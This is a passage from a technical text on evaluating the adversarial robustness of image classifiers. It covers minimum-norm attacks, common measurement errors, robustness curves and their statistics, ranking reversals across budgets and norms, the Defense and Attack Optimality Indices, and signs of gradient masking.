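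Some images are also much easier to attack than others. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) applied ordinary noise and contrast changes of at most 0.15 in ℓ∞ to the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. At least one network's prediction changed on 9,615 of these images, which they call fragile. Fragile images were also easier to attack. Adversarial examples made with PGD on AlexNet also fooled SqueezeNet for 75% of the fragile images and 24% of the rest.

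They then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 images at random, 10,000 times. Between the highest and lowest draws, the success rate of such transfers from one network to another differed by up to 12.5 percentage points, and the average size of the changes differed by up to 1.01 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error with 1,000 images is 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws should lie nearly four standard errors on either side of the average, so chance alone gives a range of about 12 points. A single draw will usually be much closer to the average than these extremes. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures don't carry over directly to minimal distances, because a change that transfers between networks is usually larger than the smallest change that fools the second one.

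Ozbulak and colleagues found that the ratio of the second-highest class probability to the highest partly predicts which images need only small changes. This fits the formula for linear classifiers, in which a small gap between two classes means a short distance. By leaving out the images with the highest and lowest ratios, they reduced the largest differences to 7.6 points, 0.71 and 0.01. This seems a mistake for a robustness curve, which should include images with small distances. It is safer to keep them and attack the same images on every network, because an unlucky draw then shifts all the results in much the same direction.

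### Misclassified images and failed attacks

Papers differ on whether to include images that the network misclassifies before any attack, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. These images have a distance of zero, so including them lowers the average. If a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images and the other 900 have an average distance of 0.5, the average is 0.45 with the misclassified images and 0.5 without them.

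Dropping failed attacks distorts the results more, because the attack tends to fail on the images with the largest distances. Suppose it succeeds within the cap on 800 of those 900 images and fails on 100. If the researcher drops the 100 failures, every remaining image has a distance within the cap, so the robust accuracy at the cap appears to be 0% instead of the correct 10%.

An image recorded as "larger than the cap" stays in the count but has no number to average. Replacing each such entry with the cap gives a lower bound on the mean found distance. The median is unaffected as long as fewer than half of the images have such an entry. The entry applies only to the found distance, so the minimal distance may still be below the cap.

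It also helps to log whether the attack found only a change that was too large or found none of any size. Finding none points to a fault in the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) explain in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that an adversarial example always exists when the size of the change is unlimited, because the permitted pixel range contains images of every class. They suggest testing for this fault by running an unlimited attack on a small random sample of the images. Cinà and colleagues saw such failures on a CIFAR-10 network with a certified defence. With no limit on the number of altered values, σ-zero had an ℓ0 success rate of 100% and FMN only 93.6%.

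### Batches and logs

A graphics processor handles many images in parallel, so attacks run on batches. Cinà and colleagues used batches of 128 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for ImageNet, whose images are larger; Scionis and colleagues mostly used 500 and 100. Each image in a batch still needs its own radius or penalty weight and its own record of the best change so far.

Fixed-budget attacks that search for the smallest successful ε are hard to run on batches of images, because the search soon needs a different ε for each image. Of the software libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested, only Adversarial Library allowed this within a batch. With the others, a researcher has to attack images one at a time or group those that need the same ε.

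Many attack programs also fail to keep the best result. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returns the last point of the run. If a 100-step attack crosses the decision boundary at step 60 but ends back on the original side, the program returns a correctly classified image and loses the adversarial example it had found. Wrapping the attack in a function that stores the best point so far fixes this.

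Cinà and colleagues wrapped the network instead, which works for any attack without changing its code. Their wrapper counts the forward and backward passes for each image and stores the smallest successful change. Once an image has used up its queries, the wrapper outputs the correct class and a zero gradient for it. The attack keeps running without crashing but can't find a smaller change for that image, while the other images in the batch continue.

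A single image can still crash the attack on a whole batch. Cinà and colleagues report that the original program for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. The DeepFool program in Torchattacks crashes if a label equals the number of classes, which can happen when the classes are numbered from 1 instead of 0. Saving the results after every batch is therefore worthwhile, as is rerunning a crashed batch in smaller pieces to find the image responsible.

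Cinà and colleagues identify each image in their log by a hash, a short code computed from the image data. They can then match results from different runs even if the images came in a different order, and other researchers can check that they have the same images without receiving copies. For each image, the log records the distance, the number of forward and backward passes, and the run time. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Adversarial Library has a function that runs an attack at a fixed batch size and reports the run time and number of passes.

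The log should also include the class each adversarial example reaches, because this is needed to map class pairs. Scionis and colleagues record the distance every 10 queries, so a single run of 1,000 queries also gives the results for smaller query limits.

### Errors that the program does not report

Some mistakes cause no crash and show up only in the results. The second classification in step 5 catches several of them if it uses the stored images rather than the attack's report of success.

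A common mistake is to measure distances on the wrong scale. Most image networks expect normalised inputs, so the user subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by the channel's standard deviation. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation is about 0.25, so normalisation makes every change about four times as large. A change of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.125. If someone computes the distances after this step, the network looks four times as robust in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, while the ℓ0 distance stays the same. An ℓ∞ distance above 1 must be on the wrong scale, but smaller ones can look plausible.

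Normalisation also makes the usual pixel limits wrong. It puts black at about −2 and white at about 2. An attack that still clips to the range from 0 to 1 turns every pixel darker than average into an average one, so even its first step is a large change. Making normalisation the first layer of the network fixes both problems, because the attack then works on the original scale from 0 to 1.

Saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files causes a different error. These files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, 1/255 apart, so saving rounds every value to the nearest level. The original values already lie on these levels, so any change smaller than half a step, or 0.00196, disappears. For example, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image alters each by only 0.0018, and rounding removes it entirely. Larger changes survive in part, but a minimal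 adversarial example lies just across the boundary, so even a slight shift can move it back across.

The signs that images were rounded when saved are adversarial examples that work during the attack but fail after reloading, and ℓ∞ distances that are all multiples of 0.0039. Storing the images as floating-point numbers prevents this rounding. A researcher who wants the smallest change to an 8-bit image has to check success after rounding. The minimal distance is then at least as large as without rounding, because the attacker has fewer images to choose from.

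Networks also behave differently in training mode, which is easy to leave on by accident. Dropout then switches off random units at every pass, so the same image can get two different answers. An attack makes hundreds of passes and keeps the smallest change that succeeded, which may have worked only because of the units that happened to be off. The measured distances are then too small, and some of the stored examples fail the second classification once dropout is off.

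In training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch, and altering one image affects them all. Shuffling the images into different batches reveals this dependence, because the logits of an unaltered image then change by more than tiny rounding differences.

Pintor and colleagues propose a general test for unstable outputs. They take 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of an image and compare the loss at each with the loss at the image itself. If the average difference is 10% or more, the outputs may be unstable. Against defences that use randomness on purpose, the attack has to average the loss over many passes.

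Distances can also be too large because the attack does not minimize them. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD typically uses its whole budget. With a budget of 8/255, it usually returns a change of size 8/255, even when 1/255 would have been enough to change the predicted class. If a script records this size as the distance, nearly all the successful attacks have the same distance, and the robustness curve drops at a single point. Searching for the smallest successful ε, as described in the previous section, avoids this.

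Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. The measured distance between the original and the returned image is then 0, so the most robust images are recorded as the least robust. A distance of 0 for a correctly classified image is a sure sign of this error.

### What the run costs

The number of passes is the number of images times the queries per image. With 1,000 images and 12,000 queries each, the most that Scionis and colleagues allow their combined attacks, the run takes 12 million passes. In batches of 500, that is 24,000 batch passes, which take 40 minutes if each lasts a tenth of a second.

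A full set of targeted attacks needs one run per image and wrong class. With 1,000 images and 1,000 queries per run, the cost depends mainly on the number of classes:

| Run | Wrong classes per image | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| One untargeted run | – | 1 million |
| Targeted runs, CIFAR-10 | 9 | 9 million |
| Targeted runs, ImageNet | 999 | 999 million |

Targeting every wrong class on ImageNet would take more than 11 days for a single network, at the same tenth of a second per batch and with batches of 100. Scionis and colleagues instead target only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which reduces the number of passes on ImageNet to 9 million per attack. This is sensible for measuring the untargeted distance, because the nearest wrong class is probably among the nine. A complete map of class pairs would need the other 990 as well.

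These figures are upper limits for attacks that can stop early. AutoAttack, for example, skips images that one of its earlier attacks has already flipped. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it used between 183 queries per image, on a network with a robust accuracy of 0%, and 7,566, on one with 77.1%. Robust networks therefore take more queries to test, and the number is hard to know in advance. Counting steps instead of passes can also mislead. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and CW that use two backward passes per step when one is enough.

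### A small data set

The invented log below shows the result of such a run for a network that sorts images into cats, dogs and trucks. The distances are in ℓ2 and the cap is 2.0. The log covers four images of each class. The network misclassifies the fourth cat as a dog before any attack, so its distance is 0. Each of the other 11 images went through two targeted runs, one for each wrong class. At 1,000 queries per run, the 22 runs used 22,000 queries.

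| Image | To cat | To dog | To truck | Untargeted | Class reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | – | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | dog |
| Cat 2 | – | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | dog |
| Cat 3 | – | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.55 | dog |
| Cat 4 | – | 0 | not attacked | 0 | dog |
| Dog 1 | 0.3 | – | 1.2 | 0.3 | cat |
| Dog 2 | 0.6 | – | 1.0 | 0.6 | cat |
| Dog 3 | 0.7 | – | 1.3 | 0.7 | cat |
| Dog 4 | 0.8 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | cat |
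| Truck 1 | 1.05 | 1.4 | – | 1.05 | cat |
| Truck 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | – | 1.2 | cat |
| Truck 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | – | 0.9 | cat |
| Truck 4 | 1.1 | > 2.0 | – | 1.1 | cat |

The untargeted distance is the smaller of the two targeted distances. For the fourth truck, the attack aimed at dog failed, but the attack aimed at cat succeeded at 1.1, so the untargeted distance is 1.1. The failure affects only the distance from truck to dog.

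## Drawing and comparing robustness curves

For n images with found distances d(x₁), …, d(xₙ), the height of the robustness curve at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(xᵢ) > ε) / n.

Drawing a robustness curve starts with sorting the distances from smallest to largest. The curve begins at the accuracy on unaltered images and drops by 1/n at each nonzero distance. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives every point of the curve, while a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε. Because the attack can overestimate the minimal distances but not underestimate them, the measured curve lies on or above the true curve.

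The twelve untargeted distances in the log above are, in increasing order, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2. The table gives some points on their curve (Network 1). Network 2, also invented, misclassifies the same cat and has a distance of 0.6 on each of the other eleven images.

| Budget ε | Images with a larger distance, Network 1 | Robust accuracy, Network 1 | Robust accuracy, Network 2 |
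|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 41.7% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The two curves coincide below 0.2. Network 2 leads from 0.2 to 0.6, and Network 1 leads from 0.6 to 1.2. Network 2 is ahead by 25 points at 0.5 and Network 1 by 42 points at 0.7, so someone who tests at only one of these values will prefer the network that does worse at the other.

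Papers plot the same information in different ways. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots the robust error, 1 − ρ(ε), so its curves rise. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) also reports an attack success rate, which for untargeted attacks counts only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. This rate equals 1 − ρ(ε)/ρ(0). At a budget of 0.5, Network 1 has a robust accuracy of 66.7%, a robust error of 33.3% and an attack success rate of 27.3%.

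### Reducing a curve to one number

The area under the curve equals the mean distance. Each of the n images adds 1/n to the height of the curve at every budget below its distance d, so it adds d/n to the area, and these contributions sum to the mean. The area is 0.65 for Network 1 and 0.55 for Network 2. Scionis and colleagues call this area AUREC, for "area under the robustness evaluation curve".

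The mean uses every image, but a few very robust ones can raise it a lot. If the most robust truck had a distance of 2.4 instead of 1.2, the mean for Network 1 would rise from 0.65 to 0.75, but the curve would not change at any budget below 1.2.

The median does not have this problem. It is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images, here 0.65 for Network 1 and 0.60 for Network 2. But it is still a single point on the curve, found by fixing the accuracy at 50% instead of the budget. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Dong and colleagues tested has a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.030 and a robust accuracy of 48.3% at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), so the two results describe almost the same point. The median is also useless for a network that gets fewer than half of the unaltered images right, because it is 0 before any attack. This is the case for an ImageNet network in the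 same comparison, which has an accuracy of 49.0%.

A compromise is the area up to a limit c, which equals the mean distance after replacing every distance above c with c. With c = 0.5, the area is 0.41 for Network 1 and 0.46 for Network 2, so the order reverses. This summary is suitable when no attacker can make changes larger than c. It also works when some images have no successful change up to the cap, if c does not exceed the cap.

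### Differences that chance could produce

Each point on the curve is a share of n images, so the standard error from the previous section applies to it. At a budget of 0.5, the standard error is 13.6 percentage points for Network 1 with its twelve images. With 1,000 images and the same accuracy, it would be 1.5 points.

This holds for one budget chosen in advance. A statement about the whole curve, for example that it stays above some level up to ε = 1, needs a wider margin. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a curve from n randomly drawn images lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the curve for all possible images, at every budget at once, with probability at least 95%. For 1,000 images, this margin is 4.3 percentage points.

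Two networks tested on the same images allow a sharper comparison. At a given budget, let a be the share of images that only the first network withstands, and b the share that only the second withstands. The difference in robust accuracy is a − b, with a standard error of

√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n).

At a budget of 0.5, Network 2 withstands attacks on three images where Network 1 fails, and there are no images where only Network 1 succeeds, so a = 0 and b = 0.25. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of 12.5 points. Treating the two results as independent would give a standard error of 15.8 points.

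For the area, the median or any other summary, a paired bootstrap does the same job:

1. Draw n images at random from the n tested, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary for both networks on this draw, and record the difference.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For the two invented networks, the difference in area is 0.10 and the range is roughly −0.07 to 0.27, so twelve images are too few to tell which network has the larger mean distance. With 1,000 images and the same spread, the range would shrink to about 0.08 to 0.12. If the test set has a fixed number of images per class, step 1 should draw within each class. The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from sampling test images, so it can't be used to detect whether the attack was weaker on one network than on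 the other.

### From spam filters to image networks

Curves of this kind are older than the research on adversarial images. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) compared eight spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014. The filters combined two types of linear classifier with four vocabulary sizes (1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words). The attacker could add or disguise a limited number of words in each spam e-mail, which amounts to an ℓ0 budget. Since the filters were linear, the best attack was to change the words with the largest weights first.

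All eight filters did about equally well without an attack. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates and reached zero at 30 to 50 changed words. One filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 words, stayed clearly ahead at every attack budget, which was a reason to choose it that ordinary accuracy did not show.

The horizontal axis can also show quantities other than distance, such as the share of malicious samples that an attacker adds to the training data. Biggio and colleagues increased this share in another experiment, on detecting network intrusions, and compared two settings of the same classifier. The setting that did slightly better without an attack fell behind when only about 1% of the training data was malicious, while the other hardly changed until the share passed 30%.

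*Wild Patterns* calls such plots security evaluation curves and recommends them for any thorough test. It also objects that minimal adversarial examples support a guarantee only against an average size of change, not against the worst case. This is true of the mean distance, since a mean of 0.65 doesn't show how many images fail at 0.3, but it isn't true of a curve drawn from the same distances. If these distances are the true minima, ρ(ε) is exactly the accuracy that remains when every image receives the worst change within ε.

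Dong and colleagues compared 16 image networks, some defended and some ordinary, under 15 attacks, and drew two kinds of curve. The first plots accuracy against the budget. The second fixes the budget and plots accuracy against the strength of the attack, meaning the number of iterations or queries. They consider a network whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. The second curve measures how much work an attacker must do, not how far away the decision boundary is.

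Their results also show that a measured curve depends on the attack as well as the network. Against a single-step attack at 8/255, an ensemble defence called ADP and a network with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) both had an accuracy of 56.0%. When the attack took many small steps, ADP's accuracy fell to 12.2%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only to 48.3%.

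Göpfert and Göpfert (2019) introduced the name "robustness curve" in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* and proposed the curve as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, which are taken at a single budget. A year later, Risse and colleagues found that of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three leading machine learning conferences, 12 gave results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and five for a wide range.

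### Rankings that change with the budget

Risse and colleagues then showed what a single budget can hide. They took small CIFAR-10 networks trained in five ways and measured each on the full test set under ℓ∞. Their results, converted from error to accuracy, are:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
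| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, all budgets within the usual range for CIFAR-10. Some of the gaps are only one point, too small to rank the methods. But KW trails adversarial training by 5 points at 1/255 and leads it by 19 at 8/255, a reversal far too large to be chance.

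Two robustness curves can in principle cross any number of times. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, Risse and colleagues construct data and two classifiers so that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other. The inputs lie on a line, and each classifier is a single threshold. The thresholds are so far apart that, within these budgets, inputs of one class determine the first curve and inputs of the other class determine the second. The distances of these inputs from each threshold set the budgets at which each curve drops, so those budgets can be chosen freely.

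Curves can also cross because a network was trained for the perturbation size used in the test. Two of the networks that Risse and colleagues examined, one for handwritten digits and one for pictures of clothing, had been optimised for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Both curves bend at about that budget, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to it. Network 2 is the extreme case, with every correctly classified image at the same distance of 0.6. A test at 0.5 would count all of these images as robust and would not show that they can all be misclassified at 0.6.

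Dong and colleagues found that the robustness curves of two training methods, TRADES and PGD-based adversarial training, cross. TRADES was more accurate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Both budgets are larger than the 8/255 used to train these networks, so a table of accuracies at 8/255 would not show the reversal.

The broadest evidence is from Scionis and colleagues (July 2026), who measured 30 networks with defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 (C1 to C20) and 10 on ImageNet (I1 to I10), under all four norms. One pair whose curves cross is C9, which Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together, and C19, which was trained against ℓ∞ only. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 leads by 70.3% to 58.9%. With 1,000 images per network, this gap is more than five standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. At larger budgets the order reverses, and C9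 has a slightly larger area under its curve overall.

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the networks at each. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ on ImageNet.

These counts probably overstate the instability. At the standard ℓ2 budget, seven CIFAR-10 networks have accuracies between 62.2% and 66.7%, so a change of three or four points can move a network five places. At very large budgets, nearly all accuracies are close to zero, so a handful of images can change a network's rank. Some shifts are clearly more than noise, though. C8, which was trained against ℓ1 changes, is 14th at the standard ℓ2 budget but third by area.

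Under ℓ∞, crossings beyond the standard budget seem to be rarer. Scionis and colleagues report only one, between I1 and I3 on ImageNet. By their figures, the curves of I3 and I4 must also cross, because I3 has higher accuracy at the standard budget (54.1% against 51.3%) but a smaller area under its curve. I4 must therefore have higher accuracy at some other budgets, possibly below the standard one.

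### Rankings that change with the norm

For a linear classifier with two classes and no pixel limits, changing the norm only rescales the curve horizontally. The norm affects only the denominator of the distance formula, which is the same for every input, so changing it multiplies all the distances by the same factor. For example, weights of (3, 4) have an ℓ2 length of 5, which is the denominator for ℓ2 distances, and an ℓ1 length of 7, which is the denominator for ℓ∞ distances. Every ℓ∞ distance is therefore 5/7 of the corresponding ℓ2 distance.

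Risse and colleagues show that the robustness curves of two linear classifiers can cross in one norm and not in another, because changing the norm rescales each classifier's distances by its own factor. Suppose classifier 1 has weights (1, 0) and an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 on every input. Classifier 2 has weights (1, 1), with ℓ2 distances of 0.9 on half the inputs and 1.2 on the rest. The ℓ2 curves cross at 1.0. Under ℓ∞, the distances of classifier 1 stay at 1.0, while those of classifier 2 shrink to 0.64 and 0.85, so classifier 1 is at least as robust at every perturbation size.

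For deep networks, even the shape of the robustness curve can change with the norm. The table shows where six of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks rank by area in each norm, based on measurements by Scionis and colleagues.

| Network | Trained against | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
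| C12 | ℓ∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The top-ranked network in each of the four norms was trained against that norm, but ranks outside the top ten in at least one other. Training against several norms doesn't guarantee a high rank in all of them either. C9 was trained this way and ranks only 15th under ℓ∞. C12 has the most even results, never ranking below eighth, although it was trained only against ℓ∞.

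C6 still classifies 62.7% of images correctly at the standard ℓ2 budget, so some of its robustness to ℓ∞ changes carries over to ℓ2. It ranks 16th because most of the other networks, including several trained against ℓ2 itself, do better. This does not necessarily conflict with Dong and colleagues, who found that the robustness of networks trained against ℓ∞ changes carries over to ℓ2, because they compared these networks mostly with weak defences and ordinary training.

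Drawing a separate robustness curve for each norm avoids having to combine distances measured in different norms. These distances are not comparable, so a single ranking could not simply average them and would have to weight the norms.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that ranks networks within one norm without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any network in the pool achieves:

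d_def(x) = max over all networks f of d(x; f).

The defence frontier is the robustness curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the best real network is on that image. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a network is the area under its robustness curve divided by the area under the frontier.

Both areas run up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. No network in the pool has a distance beyond that point, so each area is simply a mean:

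DOI(f) = (mean distance of f) / (mean of d_def).

For the two invented networks, the mean of the per-image maxima is 0.729. Network 1 therefore scores 0.65/0.729 = 0.89 and Network 2 scores 0.55/0.729 = 0.75. Neither reaches 1, because Network 2 does better on several cats and dogs and Network 1 does better on all the trucks. In the real pool, C6 has the best ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10, at 0.877.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the pool. Adding networks can change every score, but not the order of the existing networks. For example, a third invented network with a distance of 3.0 on the fourth truck and 0 on everything else would be nearly worthless, but adding it would raise the mean of the maxima to 0.888 and lower the scores of the first two networks to 0.73 and 0.62. Their order and the ratio between their scores would not change, because both scores have the same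 denominator. The index therefore ranks networks exactly as mean distance does.

When Scionis and colleagues tripled the queries per image from 4,000 to 12,000, the ℓ0 score of C9 rose from 0.608 to 0.646, even though its distances could only have become smaller. The ratio went up because the area under the frontier shrank by a larger proportion. The order was more stable than the values, and stayed the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

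A more serious weakness is that the index gives equal weight to every budget up to the end of the frontier. A lead of ten points between 1.0 and 1.1 adds as much to the area as the same lead between 0 and 0.1. Network 1 gets the higher index even though Network 2 is better at every budget from 0.2 up to 0.6. If no attacker can exceed 0.5, the wrong network gets the higher index. At large budgets, it is also unclear whether the original label is still correct for the altered image. Although the index needs no reference budget, equal weighting is still a choice.

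Computing both areas only over budgets below a stated limit c would remove this weakness, but the choice of c would need to be justified. Scionis and colleagues themselves advise against relying on the area alone when choosing between two defences, and recommend examining the part of the curve that matters for the application.

### The case for a fixed budget

A fixed budget makes sense when there is a reason for its value. In the intrusion example of Biggio and colleagues, the better setting depends on whether an attacker could realistically control more than about 1% of the training data. The curve shows where the better setting changes, but choosing between the settings requires knowledge of the attacker. Risse and colleagues, who argue for whole curves, agree that one still needs some way to judge which changes are small, especially where curves cross.

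A shared budget also makes results comparable across papers. Someone who tests a new CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 can compare the result with those of many earlier networks without attacking them again. Drawing the earlier networks' curves would require all their adversarial distances, which many papers do not publish.

The third advantage is that an attack with a fixed budget takes less computation, since it can stop at its first success, while a minimum-norm attack has to keep searching for a smaller perturbation. The fixed-budget test can also be stronger at its own budget, though it isn't always. On 13 networks that Scionis and colleagues had not used to choose their attacks, AutoAttack found ℓ∞ accuracies at the standard budget that were on average 0.2 points lower than those found by their own combination of attacks with up to 12,000 queries per image. Under ℓ2, their combination did better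 by 1.5 points.

Two curves can sometimes be compared before all the queries have been run, because more queries can only lower a measured curve. If a new network's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the full curve of an established one, the remaining 8,000 queries cannot change the ranking. Scionis and colleagues show this for C9 and C6 under ℓ∞. However, the argument assumes that the curve of C6 is final, and a stronger attack might lower it too.

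Researchers can keep most of the benefits of a fixed budget by marking the standard budget on the curve and stating the accuracy there. If they also publish the distance for each image, others can read off the accuracy at any budget and run the paired comparison against their own network.

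## Checking how close the distances are to the true minimum

The distances an attack finds can only be too large, so a weak attack makes the robustness curve too high. A researcher can add attacks and queries until the curve stops changing, but the true curve may still be lower.

Running more attacks can show that a distance was too large, but can't confirm that it is the minimum. A guaranteed lower bound can confirm this, but computing a useful one takes too long for large networks.

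### A pool of attacks as the yardstick

The simplest check is to run several attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier. It lies on or below the curve of every attack in the pool. In their benchmark, AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues built such frontiers from up to 42 attack programs per norm and scored each program by how close it came. Scionis and colleagues call this score the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

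AOI = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier. An attack that never succeeded within ε₀ would leave a flat curve with area ρ(0) · ε₀. The ratio therefore divides the area that this attack removes by the area that the whole pool removes.

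Take the invented log of twelve images as the frontier. Its area is 0.65, it reaches zero at 1.2, and the accuracy on unaltered images is 11/12, so ρ(0) · ε₀ = 1.1. Suppose a weaker attack finds 0.5 instead of 0.2 on the first cat and 0.6 instead of 0.3 on the first dog, and matches the frontier everywhere else. Its area is 0.70, and its index is

(1.1 − 0.70) / (1.1 − 0.65) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89.

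The index penalizes failures less on images with larger distances. An attack that matched the frontier on every image except the first cat, where it found nothing, would score 0.81. If it failed only on the fourth truck, whose distance is 1.1, it would score 0.98. If it failed only on the second truck, at 1.2, it would score a perfect 1, because the areas are computed only up to 1.2. Readers therefore also need the attack's success rate with no size limit, and Cinà and colleagues report both.

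No single attack reached 100% in these tests. The best averages over five CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 92.9% in ℓ2 to 98.4% in ℓ0. The choice of implementation could matter far more than the choice among good algorithms. In ℓ1, the original APGD implementation scored 90.9% and the one in the ART library about 26%. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original scored 39.1%, while the version in Adversarial Library, which uses a different loss function by default, scored 97.0%. Running the same attack from a second library is an easy way to catch a bad implementation.

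### Attack ensembles against AutoAttack

A full pool takes too many queries for routine use. Scionis and colleagues therefore looked for a smaller combination, or ensemble, that comes close to the frontier of their pool. Their procedure is greedy:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to any higher multiple of 100 queries, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the gain in the average index by the number of added queries, and make the change with the best ratio.
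4. Repeat until the total is used up or no change helps.

They saved the ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble contains the previous one, so a user can start with the smallest and extend the same run later. They chose the allowances on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, and the two groups' average indices differed by less than 0.4 points.

The table compares the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The AutoAttack averages come from the values for the individual networks. The last two columns show the number of networks on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack, first over the whole curve and then at the standard budget.

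| Norm | AOI, 4,000 queries | AOI, 8,000 | AOI, 12,000 | AOI, AutoAttack | Whole curve | Standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 97.1% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles have a clear advantage in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, I3, accuracy at the standard ℓ2 budget was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, so nearly a quarter of the images that AutoAttack counted as robust were not. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack still leads at its own budget, but by at most 0.9 points on any of the 13 networks. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, the approximation slightly worsens AutoAttack's result on the index.

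If AutoAttack succeeds on an image at 8/255, that image's true minimum distance is at most 8/255. A researcher can then replace any larger distance found for that image with 8/255.

An index of 99.6% means that the ensemble nearly reproduces its own pool, but the pool itself could still be more than 0.4% from the true minimum. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients or contain steps that have no gradient. AutoAttack is partly protected from this problem because one of its four attacks, Square, uses only the network's outputs. The other three (two versions of APGD, and FAB) use gradients.

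### When gradients mislead the attacks

Gradient masking can make every attack in such a pool fail for the same reason. For example, defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, produces networks with very large logits. If the true class's logit is 120 above a wrong class's, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵², which rounds to zero in the 32-bit numbers that most programs use. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on this probability, so it becomes zero too, and an attack that uses this loss stops moving, however close the boundary is. Carlini and Wagner got round the defence by using the gap between two logits, which still has a usable gradient.

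Other defences round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the first layer. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass but treat it as a layer that leaves its input unchanged in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is approximate, but it gives the attack a useful direction.

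Several observations suggest that a network masks its gradients:

- Random noise, or a change computed on another network, flips the label at a size below the found distance.
- An attack that uses no gradients finds clearly smaller changes on many images.
- A single large step succeeds more often than many small ones within the same budget.
- The gradient is exactly zero for many images.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images, which can also be due to a fault in the program.

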